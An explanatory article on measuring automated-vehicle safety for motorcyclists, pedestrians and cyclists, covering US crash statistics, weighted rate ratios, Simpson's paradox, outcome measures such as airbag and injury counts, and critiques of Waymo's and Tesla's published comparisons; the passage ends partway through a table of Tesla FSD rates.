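# Measuring the safety of automated vehicles for motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians

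## Who is at risk outside the car, and what the safety claims compare

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. Companies, regulators and researchers usually judge their safety by comparing how often the vehicles crash per mile with how often human drivers do. Waymo, which runs taxis with no human driver in several US cities, and Tesla, whose cars can steer and brake while the owner supervises, both publish such comparisons.

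A safety claim based on a single crash rate can be true without showing whether automated vehicles are safer for motorcyclists. The rate pools every crash of the chosen kind, and most people hurt in crashes are inside cars. If software prevents most collisions between cars, the pooled rate falls sharply, even if the software is worse than a human driver at noticing motorcycles. The same applies to pedestrians and cyclists. Safety researchers call all three groups vulnerable road users, meaning people on the road without a vehicle body around them.

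### Deaths and injuries by type of road user

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024. The figures below come from its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), except those in the last column, which are projections from its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

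| Road user | Deaths, 2024 | Share of deaths | Injured, 2024 (estimate) | Share of injured | Deaths, 2025 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars, SUVs, pickups and vans | 22,713 | 58% | 1,908,301 | 79% | 20,490 |
| Motorcyclists | 6,228 | 16% | 86,887 | 4% | 5,758 |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 18% | 71,635 | 3% | 6,529 |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 3% | 52,887 | 2% | 1,148 |
| Everyone, including truck and bus occupants | 39,254 | 100% | 2,422,195 | 100% | 36,640 |

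Motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists made up 37% of the dead but about 9% of the injured, so a claim about injury crashes is mostly about people in cars. The share of US road deaths among people outside a vehicle rose from 20% in 1996 to a record 38% in 2024.

Motorcyclists are far more likely to die per mile travelled than people in passenger cars. Motorcycles covered only 0.7% of the miles that US vehicles drove in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026). In 2023 motorcyclists died at a rate of 31.54 per 100 million miles, nearly 28 times the rate of 1.13 for people in passenger cars. In 2024 the rates were 28.00 and 1.05, a ratio of almost 27. The drop in the motorcyclist rate may not be a real improvement, because deaths fell by only 2% while the official estimate of motorcycle miles, which fluctuates from year to year, rose by 10%.

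The "28 times" figure describes the danger to a rider per mile ridden. A claim about an automated car concerns the harm the car does per mile it drives, so the useful figure is motorcyclist deaths divided by the miles driven by all traffic. That figure should exclude crashes with no other vehicle, which killed 2,125 of the 5,950 riders (not counting passengers) who died in 2024. The other 3,825 deaths amount to about one for every 860 million miles of US traffic.

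Road death rates also vary widely between countries. In 2024, Great Britain had 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*. The US rate was 11.9, about two and a half times as high. Within a country, total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Road deaths in Great Britain fell by 4% to 1,538 in 2025, as the transport research company TRL (2026) reported, but motorcyclist deaths rose by 13% to 384, according to provisional figures in Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026). US projections for 2025 show total deaths down 7% and cyclist deaths up 4%.

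### Why the same impact does different harm

Of the people in cars, SUVs, pickups and vans whom NHTSA counted as injured or killed in 2024, about 1 in 85 died. The proportion was 1 in 15 for motorcyclists and 1 in 11 for pedestrians. Part of the gap may come from differences in which minor injuries are reported to the police, but most of it exists because motorcyclists and pedestrians have no vehicle around them to absorb the impact.

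What injures people in a crash is mainly the sudden change in their own speed, which engineers call delta-v. When a vehicle of mass *M* moving at speed *v* hits a stationary body of mass *m*, and the two move off together, conservation of momentum gives

change in speed of the struck body = *v* × *M* / (*M* + *m*)

change in speed of the striking vehicle = *v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) gives the example of a car at 40 mph hitting an identical stationary car, which changes each car's speed by about 20 mph. If an 1,800 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at the same speed, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 38 mph, while the car slows by less than 2 mph. The car's occupants may barely feel the impact.

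A car's protection widens the gap between its occupants and the people outside it. Its structure crumples, and its belts and airbags spread the occupant's change of speed over a longer time and the force over a larger area of the body. The European Commission points out that pedestrians and cyclists have no frame, belt or airbag to absorb any of the energy. Motorcyclists have little protection beyond a helmet and clothing.

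*Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) uses data from German crashes in which people collided with the front of a passenger car to calculate the closing speed (the speed at which the two approach each other) that gives a 10% risk of serious injury. This was 18 mph for pedestrians, 27 mph for cyclists, 30 mph for motorcyclists and 70 mph for car drivers. A rider's own speed counts towards the closing speed, so a motorcyclist who hits the front of a stopped car at 30 mph has a 10% risk of serious injury. These speeds are for people of median age, which was 37 for motorcyclists. For a 65-year-old motorcyclist, the speed is about 19 mph. The motorcyclist figure is also based on the least data, with 424 people compared with 7,383 car drivers.

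*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives a more recent curve for pedestrians on US roads, based on 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a person aged 16 or older. Monfort and Mueller work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Their databases overrepresent severe crashes, so they reweighted the cases to match the national mix of injuries and then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The estimated risk of death was 10% at an impact speed of 31 mph, 25% at 37 mph, 50% at 42 mph, 75% at 48 mph and 90% at 53 mph.

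The risk of death rises steeply with speed because, in the model, each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the odds of death by about 1.13. An extra five miles per hour therefore multiplies them by roughly 2.7. The risk of serious injury starts to climb at lower speeds. IIHS's *Pedestrians and bicyclists* puts the risk of a serious or worse injury at 18% at 20 mph, 32% at 25 mph and 67% at 35 mph.

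Vehicle shape matters too. Monfort and Mueller estimated that at 35 mph, the risk of serious injury or death is 52% when the hood is as high as the median car's in their sample, and 91% when it is as high as the median pickup's. Higher hoods were also associated with a higher risk of death alone, but the sample included so few crashes that this could have been chance.

A driver or software system that brakes from 42 mph to 31 mph before hitting a pedestrian cuts the pedestrian's risk of death from about 50% to about 10%, but a crash at either speed adds one to the crash count.

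### Driver assistance and driverless vehicles

Engineers classify driving automation from level 0 to level 5, using a scale from the standards body SAE International. Most published safety claims are about two of these levels.

Driver assistance systems, or Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time while a human driver supervises throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are examples. A driverless vehicle, or Level 4, does all the driving within its operating area, the places, road types and conditions in which its developer allows it to run, and any people aboard are passengers. Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known example. NHTSA uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 systems drive themselves in some conditions but need a human ready to take over, and Level 5 systems would drive anywhere.

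Safety results for driver assistance are not evidence about driverless vehicles, or vice versa. A crash rate for a Level 2 car measures the combined performance of the software and the person supervising it. If the car stops short of a cyclist, either may have braked, and the crash rate can't separate their contributions. That record therefore doesn't apply to a car driving without a supervisor. A robotaxi's good record likewise doesn't show whether an owner supervising a different system will notice in time that it has missed a motorcycle.

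Driver assistance and robotaxis also encounter different traffic. Owners choose when to switch driver assistance on and can take over when the traffic looks difficult, while a robotaxi has to handle whatever its operating area contains. A fair comparison with human drivers would therefore need different drivers on different roads for each system.

### Crash rate, human benchmark and rate ratio

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated kind divided by the miles driven, usually per million miles. The stated kind is the outcome measure. It may be any injury, a serious injury, an airbag deployment or a death. The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers for the same outcome measure, and the rate ratio divides one by the other:

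rate ratio = system's crash rate / human benchmark

If an automated fleet has 12 injury crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 1.2 per million miles. If human drivers on comparable roads have 6.0 per million miles, the rate ratio is 1.2 divided by 6.0, or 0.2. A press release could truthfully describe this as "80% fewer injury crashes" or "one fifth as many". A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean the fleet has more injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

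Suppose that 0.1 of those 6.0 human crashes per million miles injure a motorcyclist. Human drivers would then have about one such crash in 10 million miles. The fleet's 12 crashes might include none of this kind or three, and the overall ratio would be 0.2 in both cases. A motorcyclist needs the group rate ratio, which is the same division done only with crashes that harm motorcyclists. It would be 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, but both results would be unreliable because they rest on so few crashes.

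Deaths are even harder to compare because they are rare per mile. In 2024, the US had one traffic death for roughly every 84 million miles driven, one pedestrian death for about every 465 million, and one cyclist death for about every 3 billion. A fleet must drive a very long distance before its deaths in any of these groups can support a comparison, so most safety claims rely on less severe, more frequent outcomes.

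### Where the US counts come from

Most human benchmarks begin with police reports. NHTSA estimates the national number of crashes, 6.18 million in 2024, from the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), a weighted sample of police reports. The injury figures in the table above come from the same sample, so they have sampling error and leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police.

NHTSA records fatal crashes in a separate database, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). It tries to include every death on a public road, so the figures are counts rather than estimates. The 2025 figures are an exception for now, because NHTSA scaled them up from a partly complete file.

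Two of NHTSA's classifications can mislead readers who compare sources. Since 2022 the agency has counted riders of motorized bicycles as cyclists instead of motorcyclists, which can distort trends that span the change. It also groups motorcyclists with the occupants of motor vehicles, so a safety claim about "nonoccupants" covers pedestrians and cyclists but not motorcyclists.

For crashes of automated vehicles, NHTSA relies mainly on its Standing General Order rather than on either database. Since 2021 the order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes directly to the agency. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, and its definition of a vulnerable road user does include motorcyclists. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end,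 so a company can't leave out a crash because the driver took over or the software switched itself off at the last moment. A crash also counts if the vehicle touched no one but its steering or braking allegedly contributed to a collision between others.

Companies must report a crash involving either a driverless vehicle or a driver assistance system within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. For driverless vehicles, they must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle had to be towed, and report lesser crashes monthly, mainly those with more than $1,000 of expected property damage. A count of all reported crashes will therefore make driverless vehicles look worse than driver assistance even if the two behave identically.

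Companies also differ in how much they know about their own crashes. A robotaxi operator generally learns of a crash quickly and in detail. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes than a competitor for that reason alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and that account is often the part that would explain how a rider or pedestrian was hit.

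The Standing General Order also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles have driven. The order provides crash counts, but the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate has to come from another source, usually the company itself.

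## How an average can improve while one group's risk rises

A fleet's overall rate ratio, R, is the average of the groups' rate ratios, weighted by each group's share of the harm under human driving. A group with a small share of that harm has little effect on R, even if its risk rises steeply.

### The overall ratio as a weighted average

Suppose human drivers cause H deaths per billion miles and an automated system causes S. Write H_g and S_g for the deaths in one group g, such as motorcyclists. Then

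w_g = H_g / H is the group's share of deaths under human driving,

r_g = S_g / H_g is the group rate ratio, and

R = S / H is the overall rate ratio.

Since S_g = r_g × H_g, the system's total S is the sum of r_g × H_g over all groups. Dividing by H gives

R = sum of w_g × r_g

The group's share of the system's own deaths is S_g / S. Because S_g equals w_g × r_g × H, and S equals R × H, this simplifies to

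group's share of the system's deaths = w_g × r_g / R

The same formulas work for injuries or any other outcome measure, as long as each harmed person belongs to exactly one group. With crash counts, the weights can add up to more than 1, because a crash that injures both a driver and a pedestrian may be counted in both groups.

The weights are shares of harm, not shares of people or miles. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) proves the equivalent result for medical treatments and gives an example with equal numbers of men and women. Without the drug, 80% of the men and 60% of the women have the bad outcome. The drug multiplies the risk by 0.25 for men and by 0.67 for women. Averaging by headcount gives an overall ratio of 0.46, but the correct ratio is 0.43 because more of the original harm fell on men.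 Weighting by miles could produce a far larger error on the road, since motorcycles cover less than 1% of US vehicle miles but motorcyclists account for 16% of traffic deaths.

Huitfeldt and colleagues also show that an overall odds ratio, which some crash studies report instead of a rate ratio, cannot always be written as a weighted average of the groups' odds ratios. In their example, a drug triples the odds of the outcome among men and among women, yet the odds ratio for men and women combined is 2.83.

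### Two invented systems

This example compares two hypothetical automated systems, each driven a billion miles on roads where human drivers cause 10 deaths over the same distance.

| Road user | Human drivers: deaths (share) | System A: deaths (share) | System A: ratio | System B: deaths (share) | System B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 7 (70%) | 0.7 (39%) | 0.1 | 0.7 (25%) | 0.1 |
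| Pedestrians | 2 (20%) | 0.6 (33%) | 0.3 | 0.6 (21%) | 0.3 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 (10%) | 0.5 (28%) | 0.5 | 1.5 (54%) | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.28 |

The weighted average reproduces the bottom row:

System A: R = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.18

System B: R = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.28

System A causes 82% fewer deaths overall than human drivers, and System B causes 72% fewer. But System A halves the risk to motorcyclists, while System B raises it by half. Although the motorcyclist ratio is three times as high for System B, this raises R by only 0.10 because motorcyclists have a weight of 0.1.

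A much worse result than that could go unnoticed in R. If occupant and pedestrian deaths stayed as in the table, the system could kill 8.7 motorcyclists per billion miles, nearly nine times as many as human drivers do, before its total reached 10 deaths per billion miles.

In real data, each group's weight depends on whether deaths or injuries are counted. With the US shares for 2024, doubling motorcyclists' risk and changing nothing else would raise R from 1 to 1.16 for deaths but only to 1.04 for injuries. Cyclists have even less influence. NHTSA projected that US pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025 while cyclist deaths rose. If cyclist deaths had also fallen by 8%, total deaths would have fallen by 7.0% rather than 6.7%.

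Front air bags helped people on average but harmed one group. Engineers designed the first generation to protect an unbelted man of average size in a severe frontal crash. The bags inflated at 140 to 200 mph, and in some crashes they killed children and small adults. In *Association of First- and Second-Generation Air Bags with Front Occupant Death*, Olson, Cummings and Rivara (2006) studied 53,249 US cars in which at least one person died between 1990 and 2002. They compared people in the same car so that differences between crashes could not distort the result.

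First-generation air bags cut the risk of death for front-seat occupants as a whole by 10%, a risk ratio of 0.90. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was 0.86 to 0.94. For children under 6, the risk rose by 66%, a ratio of 1.66 with an interval of 1.20 to 2.30. These children were about 1% of the front-seat occupants in the sample, so their higher risk had little effect on the average.

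Manufacturers then introduced redesigned air bags, many of which inflated less forcefully. The ratio for young children fell to 1.10, while the ratio for all front-seat occupants went from 0.90 to 0.89. The children's new interval, 0.63 to 1.93, is too wide to show that the redesign worked. Even a complete success would barely have changed the average, though, so someone tracking only the average could not have detected the children's higher risk or any reduction in it.

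Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use the term risk transfer for cases where total harm falls while harm to an identifiable group rises. They quote an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests that society might reject that vehicle even though 900 fewer people die.

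### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

Someone who says that an automated system harms motorcyclists disproportionately may mean one of three different things.

| Meaning | When it is true | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists make up a larger share of the deaths than under human driving | r_g is above R | Yes: 28%, up from 10% | Yes: 54%, up from 10% |
| Motorcyclists benefit less than other groups | r_g is above the other groups' ratios | Yes: 50% fewer deaths, against 70% for pedestrians and 90% for occupants | Yes: they don't benefit at all |
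| Motorcyclists face a higher risk than under human driving | r_g is above 1 | No: the ratio is 0.5 | Yes: the ratio is 1.5 |

A group becomes less safe only if its risk rises. With System A, fewer motorcyclists die per mile than with human drivers, but their share of the deaths rises because deaths among other people fall by a larger percentage. If an update to System A prevented all the remaining occupant deaths, the motorcyclist share would rise from 28% to 45% without the update harming any riders.

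A worse system can also leave each group's share of deaths unchanged. One that halved every group's deaths would cause 3.5 occupant deaths, 1 pedestrian death and 0.5 motorcyclist deaths per billion miles. Motorcyclists would make up 10% of the total, the same as under human driving. They would be no safer than with System A, and nearly three times as many people would die overall. Whether it is unfair for one group to benefit less is a separate question, which matters when a regulator sets a safety threshold.

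A group that benefits less usually ends up with a larger share of the deaths, but not always. Suppose System B killed 2.5 motorcyclists per billion miles instead of 1.5. Pedestrians would still benefit less than occupants, with a ratio of 0.3 against 0.1, but their share of the deaths would fall from 20% to 16% because the motorcyclist deaths would raise the total.

A count of deaths without mileage shows each group's share of the deaths, but not whether anyone's risk has risen. Suppose a company's vehicles have been involved in 18 deaths, 5 of them motorcyclists. Motorcyclists would then make up 28% of the deaths, against 10% under human driving. If the vehicles drove 10 billion miles, there would have been about 100 deaths with human drivers over the same distance, including 10 motorcyclists, so the fleet would have halved the risk to riders. If the vehicles drove 2 billion miles, there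 would have been about 20 deaths with human drivers, including 2 motorcyclists, so the fleet would have had 10% fewer deaths overall but two and a half times as many motorcyclist deaths.

Dividing a group's share of the system's harm by its share under human driving gives r_g / R, so finding r_g from the two shares also requires R. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares shares because few operators publish their mileage. It uses a language model to sort the written accounts of crashes that companies file under the Standing General Order into NHTSA's crash types. It then compares driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with NHTSA's sample of police-reported crashes.

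Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn across oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes involving human drivers. The driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, depending on which minor crashes were excluded and how the human drivers' crashes were weighted. Miscoding alone could explain the gap only if the language model missed more than half of these crashes.

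These figures are consistent with very different levels of safety. If R were 0.2, the rate ratio for these turning crashes would be between 0.05 and 0.09. If the vehicles crashed three times as often as human drivers, it would be between 0.7 and 1.4, so there might be no improvement. Jang therefore draws no conclusion about whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often than people do.

### Converting "fewer" into "times safer"

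Companies and journalists express the same rate ratio, R, as a percentage reduction (1 − R) or as a multiple (1 / R).

| Reduction | Rate ratio | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer | 0.50 | 2 times fewer |
| 72% fewer (System B) | 0.28 | 3.6 times fewer |
| 82% fewer (System A) | 0.18 | 5.6 times fewer |
| 90% fewer | 0.10 | 10 times fewer |
| 95% fewer | 0.05 | 20 times fewer |

Going from 90% to 95% fewer deaths than human drivers doubles the multiple, from "10 times safer" to "20 times safer", because it halves the deaths that remain. If human drivers would have caused 100 deaths, that improvement prevents 5 more. Going from no reduction to 50% prevents 50 deaths but produces a multiple of only 2. Multiples are also unstable when a fleet has had few crashes. If human drivers would have had 20 crashes and the fleet has had one, it is "20 times safer", and a second crash lowers the multiple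 to 10.

Taking a weighted average of the multiples directly gives the wrong result. System A's multiples are 10 for occupants, 3.3 for pedestrians and 2 for motorcyclists, and weighting them by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 7.9 instead of the correct 5.6. A reader who has only multiples needs to convert each one to a rate ratio before combining them.

Some companies publish the average distance between crashes, which is the inverse of a crash rate. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) analysed Tesla's quarterly reports of this figure for July 2018 to March 2021. Teslas travelled 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes with Autopilot on as they did with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. That is 32% to 57% fewer crashes per mile, with an average of 43% over the eleven quarters.

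### Changes in the traffic mix

Much of that 43% came from where people used Autopilot. Goodall took the split between road types from a study of instrumented cars, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of miles driven with only active safety features. A separate study of ordinary US drivers found that they crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

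These figures show how much the mix does by itself. Suppose Autopilot made no difference on either type of road, and set the freeway crash rate at 1:

With Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The ratio is 0.63, so Autopilot would seem to prevent 37% of crashes even if it prevented none. When Goodall adjusted both kinds of driving to the same mix of roads, the average reduction shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of the eleven quarters, the second and fourth of 2019, Autopilot had the higher crash rate. The adjustment is approximate because the road split came from only 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the twofold difference between road types also held for Teslas.

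Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people with known infections died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

Simpson's paradox can make an automated system look safer for motorcyclists overall even when it is more dangerous for them on every type of road. Suppose human drivers injure 4 motorcyclists per 10 million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and do 70% of their driving in the city. Their overall rate is 3.1. An automated system injures 5 in the city and 1.25 on freeways, which is 25% worse on both, but does only 10% of its driving in the city. Its overall rate is 1.6, about half the human rate.

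A reversal can occur only if the system and the human drivers divide their miles differently between road types. If they divide them in the same proportions, the overall ratio must lie between the lowest and highest ratios for the individual road types, and in this example it would be 1.25 whatever the proportions. The effect of a mismatch can be as large as the safety gains that companies advertise. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

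Splitting the harm by type of road user can't produce a reversal in this way, because every group's rate is divided by the same total mileage. R therefore always lies between the lowest and highest group rate ratios. Each group's ratio can still be wrong if the fleet and the human drivers in the benchmark used different roads. A fleet that mostly drives where motorcycles are rare will look safer for motorcyclists than it is when compared with a statewide benchmark.

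R can also change when every group's rate ratio stays the same, because the weights vary. Motorcyclists made up 7% of US road deaths in January 2024 and 21% in July, by NHTSA's count, which includes riders who crashed alone. With those weights, System B's motorcyclist ratio of 1.5 would add about 0.1 to R in January and 0.3 in July. A company that measured System B only in winter would report a better overall result than one that measured it in summer, although the system would be 50% more dangerous to motorcyclists than human drivers are in both seasons.

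## Counting crashes that harm people outside the car

Calculating a group rate ratio requires a count of the crashes that harm the group, and some outcome measures that companies publish omit most of those crashes. If a measure counts collisions between cars but not between cars and pedestrians, the ratio describes the risk to people in cars, no matter how many miles the fleet has driven.

### Seven outcome measures

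The table shows whether a crash in which a car hits someone would normally enter each count.

| Outcome measure | Pedestrian or cyclist | Motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Yes, if the company learns of it | Yes, if the company learns of it |
| Police-reported | Usually | Usually |
| Tow-away | Rarely, because the car can normally drive on | Sometimes |
| Airbag deployment | Rarely | Sometimes, mostly at higher speeds |
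| Any injury | Yes | Yes |
| Serious injury | Yes, if the police rate the injury as serious | Yes, if the police rate the injury as serious |
| Death | Yes, but few fleets have driven enough miles to compare | Yes, but few fleets have driven enough miles to compare |

The broadest measure counts any contact. NHTSA's Standing General Order defines a crash almost as broadly. According to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), it covers any collision with a person, another vehicle or an object that causes damage, injury or death. Most such crashes are minor. On its online safety data hub, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. That estimate rightly leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, since a car barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian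 is badly hurt.

Police reports cover most of the worst collisions, but a cyclist who gets up and rides home may never call the police. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. This underreporting mainly affects the benchmark for human drivers.

Tow-away counts depend on vehicle damage. The main federal source, NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A crash that wrecks a motorcycle but leaves the car drivable isn't covered.

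Injury counts include people outside the car if the company counts everyone's injuries. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, because counting only its own passengers' injuries would miss the harm its cars do to others. The weakness of an "any injury" count is that a crash that bruises someone's wrist counts the same as one that breaks someone's spine.

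Counting serious injuries solves that problem but depends on police reports. US police grade injuries by letter, with K for killed and A for incapacitating. When Waymo's own crash report alleges a serious or fatal injury, the company requests the police report and counts the crash if the police graded anyone's injury A or K. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". The count could therefore miss a pedestrian whose injury seemed moderate at first and proved serious later.

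Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. It includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category. If it counted serious injuries alone, a system that killed people instead of injuring them would look safer than it was.

None of the seven measures counts near misses, and drivers supervising a driver-assistance system turn some potential crashes into near misses by taking over. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video from customers' cars to train Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. They described the software failing to give motorcyclists enough space, and two had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because it had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos, and such accounts can't show how often these errors happen. But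 if they are accurate, the software made dangerous errors around people outside the car that no crash count would include.

### Why hitting a person rarely sets off an airbag

An airbag control unit uses accelerometers to measure how abruptly the car's motion changes, and it fires the airbags when the change is large enough to throw the occupants against the interior. Hitting a person outside the car affects this decision only through the force of the impact on the car, and a human body is too light to slow a car much.

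A US regulation on crash recorders gives a convenient yardstick. It defines a recordable event as one in which a restraint such as an airbag deploys or the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Airbags generally need a harder impact than the second condition. By the momentum formula for the striking vehicle, *v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*), an 1,800 kg car would have to hit these road users at the following speeds to lose 5 mph:

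- a pedestrian of 80 kg: about 117 mph
- a cyclist and bicycle of 95 kg together: about 99 mph
- a motorcyclist and motorcycle of 280 kg together: about 37 mph

Monfort and Mueller estimate that a car travelling at 42 mph would kill about half of the pedestrians it hit. Even at that speed, its airbags would probably not deploy unless it then hit something heavier.

Airbag counts will include some of the worst motorcycle crashes, because a motorcycle is heavy enough to set off a car's airbags in a fast head-on or side collision. But this assumes that the rider and the motorcycle stay together. If the rider flies over the hood, the impact on the car is smaller. At low speed, a car can knock a rider down and break the rider's leg without coming close to setting off its airbags.

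Waymo's published results show the difference between the two kinds of measure. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, by type of crash, for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The injury table has separate rows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, which together account for about 200 of the roughly 1,020 injury crashes that the benchmark predicts over that distance. The airbag table has none of these rows. Its rows cover collisions between vehicles, single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes and "all others", and "all others" accounts for only 9 of the roughly 440 airbag crashes that the benchmark predicts.

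Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes than the benchmark on both the airbag and injury measures. The two results support each other for people in cars, but the airbag result adds almost no evidence about pedestrian safety. The evidence for pedestrians is in the pedestrian row of the injury table.

### Tesla's "major collisions"

Tesla's main safety statistic for FSD counts "major collisions", in which an airbag or another pyrotechnic restraint deploys. Tesla classes a collision as minor if no restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. By the calculation above, a Tesla's collision with a pedestrian or cyclist would normally meet neither threshold, even if the person dies.

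Tesla comes close to acknowledging this when it explains its method. It rejects NHTSA's database of fatal crashes as a basis for comparison partly because the database contains "certain non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". Tesla doesn't name the object types, but pedestrians are the obvious candidates.

The best-known criticism of Tesla's figures concerns the crash data the company compared them with. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. The company had compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on all tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. At Reuters's request, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using airbag crashes for both. The multiple fell from ten to about three, raising the rate ratio from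 about 0.1 to about 0.33.

The ten-times claim combined FSD with Autopilot, an older system intended for highways. In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the figures and began to claim seven times fewer major collisions, but it kept the tow-away comparison. If the mismatch inflates the new claim by the same factor, the corrected figure would be a little over two times fewer. This is only a rough estimate, because Benedetti's calculation was for the earlier claim.

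Tesla argues that CISS is the closest match among the federal sources. The main alternative consists mostly of crashes with property damage only, and the fatal-crash database is too narrow. This is a fair reason to choose CISS, but not to use its total, because CISS also records whether airbags deployed.

The US figure for minor collisions is even less reliable, because no federal source measures them. Tesla estimated it by multiplying the tow-away figure by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

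In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2025) raised several other problems with Tesla's count. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up many of them in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office (2026) published. Three of the problems affect which crashes Tesla counts.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. At 30 mph, a car covers 220 feet in five seconds and a quarter of a mile in 30. If FSD drifts towards a cyclist, the driver takes over, and the car hits the cyclist eight seconds later, the order covers the crash but Tesla's FSD statistic leaves it out. Tesla argues that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, while Koopman argues that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much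 longer. The 30-second window also has a drawback, because it includes crashes by drivers who switched the system off for unrelated reasons, such as to park. Without the raw data, outsiders can't work out how many crashes fall between the two limits.

The second is lost data. Tesla relies on its cars to transmit crash data automatically, and it acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to the car's communication systems can prevent this. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Such losses would mostly affect crashes violent enough to destroy the car. Deaths can therefore go uncounted both when the impact is too severe for the car to report it and when the impact on the car is too slight to trigger a report.

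Third, Tesla publishes no count of deaths. It says the automatic reports don't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that Tesla must report known deaths to NHTSA anyway, faces lawsuits over many of them, and could sample injury data from its own insurance business.

### Tesla's comparison within its own fleet

Tesla considers it more important to compare its cars on FSD with its cars under manual control. Both groups have the same crash definition, sensors and data system, which removes the mismatch between defining crashes by airbags and by tow trucks. This comparison also removes most of the difference in vehicle age, which is large in the national comparison because Teslas average about 4 years old and US vehicles about 13.

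Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard the company prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe, gives the fullest version of this comparison. It covers North America from January to October 2025. Each ratio in the table is the FSD rate divided by the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions on FSD | Rate ratio, major (95% interval) | Rate ratio, minor |
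|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 0.48 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 | 29 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.41 |
| Urban collector (busy local roads) | 423 | 162 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.48 |
| Local access (mostly residential) | 82 | 49 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.52 |

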